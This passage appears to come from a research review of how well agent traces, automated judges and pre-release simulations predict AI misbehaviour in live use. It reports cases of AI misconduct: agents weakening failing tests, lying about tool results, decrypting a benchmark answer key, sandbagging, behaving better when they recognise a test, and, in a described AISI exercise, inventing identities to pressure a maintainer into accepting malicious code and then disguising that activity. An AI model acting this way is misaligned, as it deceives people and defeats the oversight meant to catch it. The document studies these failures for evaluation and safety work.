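The model was wrong about three-quarters of the time whether it was given previews or full outputs. Because the test was so hard, the similar error rates are only weak evidence that previews are as good as full outputs.

### Corrections and reasons that leave no mark

Some evidence is missing even when the log has every message and tool output. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave eight models school-level arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong number 15% of the time, usually off by one or two. They collected up to 1,000 traces per model and recorded both the true result and the one the model received.

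In one typical case, the calculator returns 29 when the right answer is 30. The agent continues with 30, without calling the calculator again or mentioning the discrepancy. An automatic detector that looks for repeated calls will report that the agent did not verify the calculator's output. Yet the agent recovered from the error, and its final answer may well be right.

Such silent corrections made up 10% to 85% of the faults whose effect the researchers could trace, depending on the model. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figure was 57% (260 of 460). These shares are approximate because the researchers used a keyword search to determine whether a correction was silent. When two people labelled a sample without seeing the automatic labels, they agreed with 75–87% of the search's hits, and the search had found only 50–71% of the cases they identified.

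The detector also made the opposite mistake, crediting agents with verification they hadn't done. One of the researchers reviewed 81 of its labels and disagreed with 14. In 12 of those, the detector had counted a repeated call as verification, for example when the agent was stuck in a loop. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as verification, since the two outside annotators agreed on this little better than chance.

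Better analysis of a trace can sometimes recover evidence that seemed to be lost. In 56 of 155 cases for one model, Adeniji and colleagues at first couldn't tell whether the wrong value had affected later steps. They improved the detector so that it recognised values inside longer calculations and in the model's text, and running it on the same traces reduced the number of unclear cases to 6.

Rereading a trace doesn't expose a wrong value when neither the model nor the judge has the true one. In a second task, five models looked up molecular energies that they couldn't calculate unaided. Where the outcome was traceable, they used a wrong value in 681 of 702 cases, and they repeated a faulty lookup in only 2 of 718. Even a complete trace of such a run can contain no sign of an error, because the wrong energy looks like any other. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem with corrupted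 tool outputs. Their five judge models could each name three candidate faults, but these included corruption in at most 5 of 25 cases. To catch these errors, a company needs a second source for the tool's result, such as a repeated query.

The model's written reasoning might reveal a silent correction or a reason for misconduct. Williams and colleagues tested how much less accurate their forecasts of misaligned behaviour became when their judge couldn't read it. They took conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and had three newer models each write a new final reply in 100,000 of them. They then used the rates of misaligned behaviour in these replies to forecast the rates in live use. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.5 on average when the judge could read the reasoning, and by 3.1 when it couldn't. If a behaviour occurs in 20 of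 every 100,000 replies, a forecast that is off by a factor of 2.5 would be 50 or 8, and one that is off by a factor of 3.1 would be 62 or about 6.

The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.115), so it may be chance, but the test covered few types of behaviour and could have missed a real effect. It also measured rates rather than individual verdicts, and a judge can get close to the right rate while missing some cases and wrongly flagging others. The old conversations were an imperfect match for current use whichever judge read the replies, and this mismatch would tend to obscure what the reasoning added. Williams and colleagues expect the importance of the reasoning to vary with the kind of misbehaviour. A judge that has the tool calls can spot an invented search result without the reasoning, but it may need the reasoning to tell a deliberate lie from a mistake.

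### Runs that stop early

A trace can also end before the agent finishes its task. Adeniji and colleagues limited each agent to 50 steps. Nemotron-3-ultra got 83.1% of arithmetic problems right over all 1,000 runs, but 95.3% over the runs in which it gave an answer. It hit the step limit in 79 runs and stopped without an answer in another 49.

The gap was wider for gpt-oss-20b on the chemistry task, even with every tool working correctly. The model scored 52% across all runs but 97% on the runs that the serving software handled properly. In many runs, the model issued several lookup calls at once, and the software failed to recognise them and ended the run.

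The 52% figure describes the service, because a user who got no answer has seen the system fail, whatever the cause. The 97% figure is closer to the model's ability but probably overstates it, because questions that need several lookups were more likely to drop out. A developer should publish both figures, with the number of unfinished runs.

Stopping a run early usually makes an agent look better behaved. If the harness had stopped the calendar agent after 32 steps, the trace would contain four honest attempts at a fix and no weakened test. A judge would be right to find no misconduct in that run, but the company would learn little about what the agent does when honest attempts keep failing. Two agents may therefore have different rates of misconduct only because their step limits differ.

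Ordinary variation between runs can be mistaken for an effect of the step limit. On a set of 30 problems, Nemotron got 21 right in its first attempt with a 50-step limit, which looked poor compared with the results with other limits. It got 27 right in each of two repeats with the same limit.

### Log entries that report success

Extra records can also mislead a judge. In *Don't Read the Log*, Xu (2026) studied agents that generate videos and use a model to judge whether each clip fulfils the request, such as one for a woman to pick up a mug and then drink from it. Xu collected 109 clips, 59 of which were visibly missing the second event, and varied the text that the judge received with the frames.

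Three open-weight models wrongly accepted 7% to 19% of the clips with the missing event when they judged by the frames alone, and 78% to 90% when they also received a log in which every step had succeeded. When told to ignore the text, they still accepted 41% to 63%. GPT-5.4-mini's rate hardly changed (12% without the log and 14% with it), and the rates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 did not change on the smaller sets that Xu could afford to run.

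The log in this experiment included an entry recording all the requested events as present, which a judge might reasonably have trusted. A second experiment removed that entry and left little more than the plan and a "success" status, which meant only that the video generator had returned a file. One of the open-weight judges still accepted 72% of 36 failed clips, compared with 14% when given only the frames.

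Agents of every kind produce entries like this. A mail tool returns "sent" when a server accepts the message, even if the address is wrong. In the calendar run, the tests passed at step 36 even though the time zone was still missing. The judges that the log misled had frames from the same clips as the judges it did not mislead, and Xu attributes the difference to how much each model had learned to rely on tool logs. A judge of a coding agent may have no evidence except the log, even if it gives little weight to logs.

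Xu proposes giving the judge only the kind of evidence that can answer each question. The judge would use the frames to decide whether the woman drank and the log to decide whether the agent wrote a plan before it called the generator. On four questions about process, the judge was right 89% to 100% of the time when it saw only the log. For the calendar agent, the right evidence would be an exported file that includes the time zone.

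### The fields that matter most

On this evidence, a company with limited storage should first keep a record of what the agent chose to do, which for most agents means the full arguments of its tool calls. It should also keep the identity of the agent or component that acted, and enough context to tell what each file name or reference pointed to at the time, since metadata can't replace any of the three.

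Tool outputs come next, in the form the model received them. Zhu and Pu's models did well without them, but only because the tools never returned misleading outputs. In Gurram's and Adeniji's experiments, the outputs distinguished an honest answer from an invented one, and a recovery from a lucky guess. If the full text is too large to store, a company could keep its length and a hash (a short code computed from the text). An auditor could then repeat the call and compare the result with the hash to confirm what the agent received, provided the tool returns the same output each time.

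Recording why a run stopped takes a few bytes and prevents the confusion between 52% and 97%. The case for keeping reasoning is less certain, but one inconclusive test does not justify deleting it, particularly for anyone studying deception.

### From small benchmarks to production

These rankings come from small and mostly artificial tests. When Zhu and Pu moved from planted faults to the 218 public traces of natural failures in three real agent systems, the best model found the decisive step in only 24.3% of cases with the full trace and in none with the contents hidden. Full traces still gave better results, but the near-perfect scores did not recur. Adeniji's agents did school arithmetic and chemistry lookups, and Xu's clips came from 36 prompts. None of the experiments involved an agent trying to hide something, and such an agent might choose its actions so that the decisive step was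 cut from the log.

The direction of these errors is more likely to carry over to production than their size, because production traces will also be missing outputs and arguments, and judges will also have to guess. How often this reverses a verdict depends on a company's limits, tools and tasks, and none of these studies measured it on production traces.

A company could measure how often an incomplete trace changes the verdict by recording 5,000 ordinary runs in full, making a second copy of each trace with the usual limits applied, and having the same judge label both. At the rates in the worked example, 100 of the runs would contain misbehaviour. The judge would catch about 90 of them from the full traces and 54 from the shortened ones, and the number of runs it wrongly flagged would rise from about 49 to 147. Roughly 134 runs would then have two different labels, few enough for people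 to read in full. They should also read a random sample of the runs where the labels agree, because the judge can be wrong both times.

The company would also need to run the judge twice on the full traces. When Zhang and colleagues repeated a test of DeepSeek-v4-pro on identical traces, the model's first choice of fault changed in 48% of cases. Without knowing how often the verdict changes when nothing is missing, the company would attribute the judge's inconsistency to its storage limits.

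## Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in live use

A complete, correctly judged trace from a test shows what an agent did in that test, but not whether it would do the same for a customer. The most direct evidence on this comes from OpenAI, which forecast how often new chat models would misbehave and counted the cases after release. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. That is fairly close, but for the newest model in the study, repeating the previous model's rates worked about as well. The evidence for long agent runs is much more limited.

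### How a test differs from ordinary work

To measure how often agents weaken failing tests, a tester could give an agent a copy of the code with the calendar bug, a limit of 50 steps and nobody to ask for help, then score the result with a program. The tester might also make the bug impossible to fix, since an agent that can succeed honestly has little reason to cheat. Each of these choices can change how often the agent misbehaves.

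| Feature of the test | Likely effect on the measured rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| Testers pick hard or tempting tasks | Raises it, because ordinary tasks offer fewer reasons to cheat |
| The task is impossible or broken | Raises it, because every honest attempt fails |
| A program scores the result | Raises it if the agent works for the score, lowers it if the agent expects the scorer to catch cheating |
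| A model or script imitates the tools | Either way: it may leave out failures that provoke misconduct, or add strange ones |
| The run stops at a step limit | Usually lowers it, because misconduct often follows failed attempts |
| No user is present | Raises the rate of unapproved actions, but removes the person an agent might mislead |
| Safeguards are off | Raises it, because filters would have blocked some of the actions |
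| Cues reveal the test | Either way, depending on what the model thinks the test is for |

A difference in the mix of tasks can by itself produce a large gap between test and live rates. Suppose an agent weakens a failing test in 30% of runs on impossible tasks and 0.2% of runs on other tasks. If half the tasks in an evaluation are impossible, the measured rate is 15.1%. If 1% of customers' tasks are impossible, the live rate is about 0.5%, roughly a thirtieth of the measured rate.

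A tester who knows how common each kind of task is in live use can reweight the results, as in the earlier example of laptops and servers. Reweighting works only if the agent behaves the same way on an impossible task whether a customer or a tester set it.

### Nineteen unsanctioned actions in a government test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. To measure the most that the models could do, AISI gave the agents live internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into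 approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Models misbehaved in ten of the 122 runs (8.2%), but that rate depends heavily on which models were tested. Anthropic's Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and took 17 of the 19 actions counted as misbehaviour. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the other five models did not misbehave in any of their 44 runs. The nine Mythos runs were also not independent, because one agent left messages and reusable accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used.

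The conditions probably raised the rate. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought this necessary. Some agents behaved this way even with the correct instructions, so the faulty prompts are only part of the explanation.

That 21% can't be used as a rate for customers, because they can't buy Mythos 5 in the configuration that AISI tested, and presumably few of them give their agents near-impossible hacking tasks. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is outside tests. It is also unsure when the agents understood that their targets were real. If they thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, the rate may overstate how often they would behave this way towards someone they knew was real. The runs are still good evidence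 that these models can sustain a deception without anyone telling them to.

### Forecasting misbehaviour from old conversations

Deployment simulation avoids several of these problems by starting from what real users asked. Williams and colleagues carry it out in five steps:

1. They draw user messages at random from the previous model's recent traffic and keep each conversation up to that message.
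2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment that imitates the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. The researchers fix the judge's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and the judge labels the replies. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, the same judge reads the new model's live replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

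They applied this to the 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations described earlier and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern the content of replies, such as hate or help with self-harm, and nine concern misaligned conduct, such as inventing search results.

The simulation forecasts were good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared them with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set covering only disallowed content and made up of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. They could compare both methods in 13 cases where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation forecasts got the direction right in 12 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

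Three of the six misses for the hard prompts concerned extremist content. Neither the old nor the new model failed any of those prompts, and the researchers counted each tie as a miss. That is fair, because prompts that no model fails cannot reveal a change. Without the extremism cases, the lead over the hard prompts is much smaller, at 9 of 10 against 7 of 10. Over all 27 cases, including those where the rate hardly moved, the score is 20 against 16.

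Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, the forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times as common as others, so even a forecast that gets only their broad order right will correlate strongly with the live rates. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the rates of GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study.

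### Where the forecasts failed

The two forecasts differ more for individual behaviours. The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Seeking needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
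| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple. It also predicted a steep fall in calculator hacking, the sham searches described earlier, but the rate more than tripled. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21, whereas assuming the old rate would continue would have given a figure too low by a factor of about 3. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

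They had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the previous model's rates overall, and the data did not support it. Their measure was the average loss per reply:

loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

*N* is the number of live replies in the sample, *K* is the number that contain the behaviour, and *p* is the forecast rate. The loss is small when the observed count is likely under the forecast rate. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p-value 0.66). Common behaviours with large errors affect this average most, and three of them largely determined the result. Lying about tools counted heavily in the simulation's favour, while fabricated facts and calculator hacking counted heavily against it.

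An earlier version of the comparison made the simulation look better (p = 0.20), partly because someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

The researchers also registered the hypothesis that the simulation would estimate rates better than the hard prompts. To get a rate from the hard prompts, they fitted a line for each category that related three earlier models' scores to their live rates. Three points are very few for fitting two parameters. With the forecasts they registered on 6 March 2026, before the release, the comparison gave p = 0.13. After the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts. With these, the comparison gave p = 0.006.

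Williams and colleagues then found an error in the hard-prompt estimates. Correcting it made those estimates stronger and left the simulation ahead in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes, they say nobody should treat this result as confirmatory. In its shorter account, OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered but does not mention that the team revised them after the release.

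The simulation is most useful when a behaviour's rate changes substantially. Its forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer doesn't know beforehand which behaviours will change, so one that trusted every forecast would sometimes prepare for changes that didn't happen.

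### A poor simulation or a change in what users ask

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because users ask the new model for different things than they did in the older conversations used for the forecast. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after GPT-5.4's release, in which the model wrote new replies in its own live conversations. This simulation used requests that users had made to GPT-5.4, so any remaining difference from the live rate had to come from the environment. The difference between the two simulations measured the effect of using older conversations.

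Suppose a behaviour occurs in 40 of every 100,000 live replies. The forecast, from a simulation on the old model's conversations, is 30, and a simulation on the new model's own conversations gives 20. The simulated environment therefore lowered the rate by a factor of 2, and using the older conversations raised it by a factor of 1.5. These errors partly cancel, leaving the forecast too low by a factor of only 1.33, so a developer who compared only the forecast with the live rate would think the method more accurate than it is.

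In the study, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main problem was generating replies through different software from the live product's, which they have since corrected. If they are right, calculator hacking would be much easier to forecast next time, but they have not yet shown this with a new release.

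Changes in what users ask could still matter more in future. All four releases belonged to one series of chat models, and people used them in broadly similar ways, so the study provides little evidence about models with new abilities, such as the payment agent mentioned earlier. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week for the same model than between releases, although OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during that time. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent traffic, which might reduce this error but can't help with requests that nobody has made yet.

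### Whether models recognise tests

When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it classified 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of live traffic and 5.1% of simulated conversations. Many of the live conversations it took for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not have thought about being tested while it worked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) raises this objection to all measurements that rely on asking the model. Williams and colleagues therefore also had a judge read the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote as it worked. The reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 26.8% of samples from tests of *scheming* (covertly working against instructions or overseers), compared with 0.018%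 in live traffic.

Most of that 26.8% comes from one test, about sabotaging a safety evaluation. It supplied roughly 6,000 of the 10,000 samples, and 43.7% of those 6,000 mentioned a test. The judge found no mention of a test in eight of the 15 scheming tests. It also found none in ordinary tests of coding and mathematics, even though GPT-5.2 could identify nearly all of these as tests when asked.

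Models may also reason about how they will be graded or monitored without settling whether they are in a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) calls such reasoning *metagaming* when it concerns feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario. For example, an agent is metagaming if it considers whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code, or if it obeys a rule because a monitor might notice a violation. Williams and colleagues found metagaming in 62% of samples from the scheming tests and 29% from SWE-Bench, a coding test, but only 0.12% of live traffic.

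Training can increase metagaming without anyone intending it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied a part of OpenAI's o3 training that aimed only to make the model more capable. The share of samples from alignment tests in which the model mentioned alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming also rose in tasks where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the broader rise.

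### Whether recognition changes conduct

Recognising a test makes at least some models behave better. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity so that it would mention tests less often. In some cases, the model then took misaligned actions more often in scenarios designed to tempt it. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* adds that one of the internal features Anthropic suppressed represented "fake or suspicious content". Suppressing it might also make the model less careful in general, so the experiment doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of recognising a test.

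*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reviews other experiments that support the same conclusion. In one, reasoning about being evaluated reduced the rate of covert misconduct. In another, it made the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety test. An evaluator who attributes all of such a model's good conduct to alignment will overestimate its safety in live use.

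The effect is far from universal. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a gap above 1% between contexts in how often they complied with requests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also found, across 37 open models, that detecting a test and changing behaviour do not always go together. A standard correction for test awareness would therefore not suit every model.

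The direction of the difference between test and live behaviour can also vary, depending on what a model thinks the test measures. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* sorted the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, by whether the model thought the user was testing its ability or its boundaries. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its ability. The researchers also inserted such thoughts into reasoning that had not mentioned a test, and 10 of 11 insertions shifted compliance in the expected direction. If the requests are harmful, a model that thinks its ability is being tested will look less safe than it is.

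Recognising a test can also provoke misconduct that would make no sense in live use, such as decrypting an answer key, because customers' questions don't come with one. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 was answering hard research questions on a test, BrowseComp. After ordinary searches failed, the model inferred that it was being tested, identified the test, and decrypted the answer key. It succeeded on two of 1,266 problems and made 16 further attempts.

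Models can also underperform deliberately. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers induced models to give wrong answers, then replaced the reasoning in which the models had discussed the evaluation. The models then answered correctly in 2,402 of the 2,419 samples examined. This is strong evidence that the reasoning caused the wrong answers, but little evidence of how often models do this unprompted, because the researchers set out to induce the behaviour.

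Schoen and Nitishinskaya's results for o3 are mixed in the same way. In a test where the model could falsify a log, later training cut metagaming from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test where good scores would lead to restrictions on the model, it raised metagaming from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya do not know whether the model in the first test had better motives or had just stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

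A model's written output is a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. Heidari and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from real conversations. For each of six open-weight models, the best probe could pick out the test prompt from a random pair of test and real prompts more than 70% of the time. Yet a judge found signs of test awareness in at most 6.1% of any model's outputs, and the probe's scores were hardly related to whether an output showed those signs. The probe may partly have learned differences in topic and style between test prompts and ordinary chat, but that would not make the models' written statements more reliable.

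The judge's instructions also strongly affected the results. For the study's Olmo models, after their training as assistants, the judge found some awareness in about 3% to 6% of outputs when it used a scale from 0 to 3. On a scale from 0 to 100, it scored 57% to 67% of outputs above zero, and most of those scores were near the top. A developer that reports how often its model mentions tests should publish the judge's instructions with the figure.

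Making a test look more realistic may not stop a model from recognising it as a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on whether the scenario was realistic. For example, a convincing copy of an office email system won't help much if no employer would set the agent's task.

For chat, this is a good argument for simulation from real conversations, where both the tasks and the setting come from users. The second simulation for GPT-5.4 also provides a way to check the model's conduct without reading its reasoning. If the model had behaved much better in simulations than with live users, its simulated rates of misbehaviour would have been consistently too low. But faults in the environment can have the same effect, so a gap would not by itself prove that the model had recognised the simulation.

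### Simulated tools and long agent runs

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because what they do next depends on what their tools return. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.5 redo the last turn of real Codex runs by GPT-5.4, while a second model simulated the tools' responses. A single turn can include many tool calls. They gave the second model the original run, so that identical calls could get identical results; the code as it was at the time; a database of past tool calls and responses; and read-only access to network services.

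To measure realism, the researchers showed another model a real and a simulated version of the same turn and asked which was real. Without the help, it judged the simulated version to be real 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had alternated between improving this model's instructions and the simulator's over eight rounds, so the test was not trivially easy to pass. A stronger model, or one that the simulator had not been tuned against, might still tell the two apart.

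A simulation can also look real without producing the behaviour seen in live use. When GPT-5.4 redid its own Codex runs with simulated tools, its rates of misalignment were roughly within the error bars of the live rates, which is encouraging. Williams and colleagues forecast higher rates for GPT-5.5 in most categories, but they publish no live rates for GPT-5.5 to compare with them, so for agents they have tested the simulated environment but not yet the forecasts.

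The simulator is also weakest when the new model departs substantially from the old one's path, which is when a forecast would be most valuable, because the original run no longer helps it. If GPT-5.5 contacts a server that GPT-5.4 never touched, the simulator may have to make up the response. Small errors also accumulate. If 1% of simulated responses are wrong in a way that affects the agent, a run with 200 tool calls has an 87% chance of containing at least one such error.

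The most worrying behaviour in AISI's test developed through exchanges with real people. After somebody publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. Regenerating the last turn of an old coding session would be unlikely to produce similar behaviour. A model could play the maintainer, but its replies might not match a real person's, and the agent's next steps would depend on them. OpenAI reports that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its estimates in preliminary experiments, but those estimates were for chat.

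Outsiders lack the private traffic to repeat OpenAI's main experiment, but other companies can try something similar with their own agents. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in simulation before customers use them. The agents choose their own tool calls, but tools that would read or change real accounts return invented responses in the right format. A batch of 100 runs takes less than ten minutes, and the simulations have caught failed tool calls and a wrongly configured server. Nubank uses the simulations to choose which versions to try with customers, and measures the outcomes in live use. This is good evidence that simulation finds faults early, but Nubank's work does not test whether the faults are equally common in live use.

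### Public conversations as a stand-in

Outside researchers can run part of the procedure on WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance. A government choosing between two models would want more reliable predictions.

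Most WildChat conversations are short. In Sheahan and Carroll's sample, about two-thirds had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Across five OpenAI models, 95% of the forecasts based on WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. The average error was about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents, such as lying about tools, as for the others. A single very large error can dominate this kind of average, so the exact multiple may not mean much. The live rates came from ChatGPT, where long agent runs are much less common than in Codex, so forecasts based on WildChat would probably be even less accurate for Codex.

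WildChat allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers reply to 10,000 of its prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The WildChat and Petri rankings of these models agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

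Sheahan and Carroll are cautious about this result, though it looks at first like the best evidence in the debate that artificial tests predict ordinary behaviour. Both scores may mainly reflect common faults, such as invented facts or badly judged refusals, in which case their agreement is weak evidence about rare and serious misconduct. The rankings could also agree because both measures mainly record improvement from one generation of models to the next. Even a perfect ranking gives no rates, so a developer could know that its new model is safer than the old one without knowing whether customers will meet ten cases of misconduct a day or a thousand.

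### Experiments that could settle it

The easiest step would be for OpenAI to publish GPT-5.5's live rates in Codex beside the forecasts it already has. For chat models, a developer would need to fix the simulation procedure before each release, then check whether its forecasts or the previous model's rates were closer to the new model's live rates. If the simulation is closer for 70% of behaviours, about 40 comparisons would probably be enough to show it, or two releases with 20 behaviours each. If it is closer for only 55%, as it was for GPT-5.4, the developer would need more than 600, and such a small advantage would hardly justify the effort. Both numbers are calculated as if the behaviours were independent, so the real ones are probably higher.

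Studying agents requires an experiment that changes one feature at a time. A company could take a random sample of live coding tasks, with the users' permission, save the code as it was at the start, and run the same model on the same tasks under test conditions. If misconduct was more common in the test, the company could restore the features of live use one by one, perhaps starting with a user who answers questions. In the calendar task, that user could tell the agent that the failing test is correct. Distinguishing a misconduct rate of 1% from one of 2% takes about 2,300 runs under each condition. Detecting a doubling from 20 cases per 100,000 runs would take nearly 120,000 runs under each condition.

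To find out whether recognising a test changes an agent's behaviour, the company should vary only the cues, such as a file named solution.py or a mention of a scorer, and measure how often the behaviour occurs, without asking the agent what it believes. If the rates are the same with and without obvious cues, recognition probably matters little for that model and that behaviour. If they differ, the company will know the likely direction of error in its existing test results.

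## What it means when a sample contains no failures

Suppose a company draws 1,000 runs of its coding agent at random, and the judge finds no weakened test in any of them. The company can rule out high rates of weakened tests, but it can't conclude that the agent never weakens them. How low a rate it can claim depends on the number of runs, how well the judge works, how closely the runs are related, and which runs could have been selected.

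### The rule of three

If each run independently has a probability *p* of containing a failure, *n* runs contain none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 1,000 clean runs, the limit is about 0.3%. If the company's agents do 100,000 runs a month, they could be weakening tests in 300 of them.

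If the true rate were at or above the limit of 0.3%, a sample of 1,000 would contain no failures at most one time in twenty. The true rate could be far lower, so the limit is not an estimate of it. With one failure in the sample, the limit would be about 4.7/n, or 0.47%. "No failures in 1,000 runs" and "one failure in 1,000 runs" are therefore compatible with many of the same rates, although the first sounds much better.

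Detecting very rare failures requires enormous samples. A random sample of 1 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. If the sample contains no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is three per million, thirty times the true rate. A 95% chance of finding even one case would require about 30 million conversations. A service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily.

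### Why the real limit is usually higher

If the judge catches only a share *s* of failures, the limit rises to 3/(ns), because the probability that a run contains a failure and the judge reports it is *ps*. In the earlier example, the judge caught 90% of bad runs from complete traces and 54% when many traces had lost the decisive part. For 1,000 runs with no reported failures, the limits are 0.33% and 0.56%.

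The company also has to estimate *s*, often from few examples. If the judge catches 18 of 20 planted test edits, its true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 72%, which would put the limit at 0.42%. If the judge can't detect a certain kind of failure at all, *s* is zero for that kind, and no number of clean runs sets a limit on how often it occurs.

Large samples seldom come back without any flags, because judges raise false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to posts breaking its rules. By its calculation, when 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest produces about as many false alarms as correct flags. At that error rate, a judge reading a million harmless conversations would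 flag about 1,000 of them. A "clean" result means that somebody reviewed those flags and dismissed them all. A reviewer who has dismissed 600 false alarms may well dismiss a real failure too, which lowers *s* further.

The limit also covers only the traffic the company could have sampled. If the log contains 94% of runs, a limit of 0.3% on the logged runs becomes 6.3% for all runs, since every missing run could be a failure. The limit doesn't carry over to next month's model, or to a tool the agent didn't have when the company drew the sample.

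Related runs provide less evidence than independent ones. Suppose a company examines 10,000 runs, 100 on each of 100 code repositories. Runs on one repository share instructions, tests and often a developer, so they tend to succeed or fail together. The usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where *b* is the batch size and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same batch. With a correlation of 0.1, this gives

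10,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 920

The limit is therefore about 0.33%, and not the 0.03% that 10,000 independent runs would give.

To see why the loss is so large, suppose a few repositories have a setting that makes the agent weaken tests in a tenth of its runs, and it never does so elsewhere. The correlation between runs on the same repository is then about 0.1. Fifty runs on an affected repository would almost certainly expose the problem, so a hundred add little, and the number of repositories matters much more than the number of runs on each. If no weakened tests appear in any of the 100 repositories sampled, up to 3% of all repositories could still have the setting, and the agent could be weakening tests in up to 0.3% of all runs.

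The correction is only approximate, because it was designed for the uncertainty of an average. If the risk varied more gradually from one repository to the next, the same correlation could give a limit nearer 0.13%. The company can avoid the problem by drawing runs one at a time from the whole month's traffic, but only for claims about that month. Predicting results on new repositories still requires a sample from many different repositories.

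### OpenAI's threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour

Showing that a model has no *new* kind of misbehaviour is harder, because nobody can instruct a judge to look for a behaviour that hasn't been described. Auditors first have to notice the pattern, and one odd reply among hundreds of thousands may not be enough to reveal it.

Williams and colleagues dealt with this by registering, before they looked at GPT-5.4's live results, how common a new misaligned behaviour would have to be for their audit to detect it. They had about 700,000 sampled replies and made three choices:

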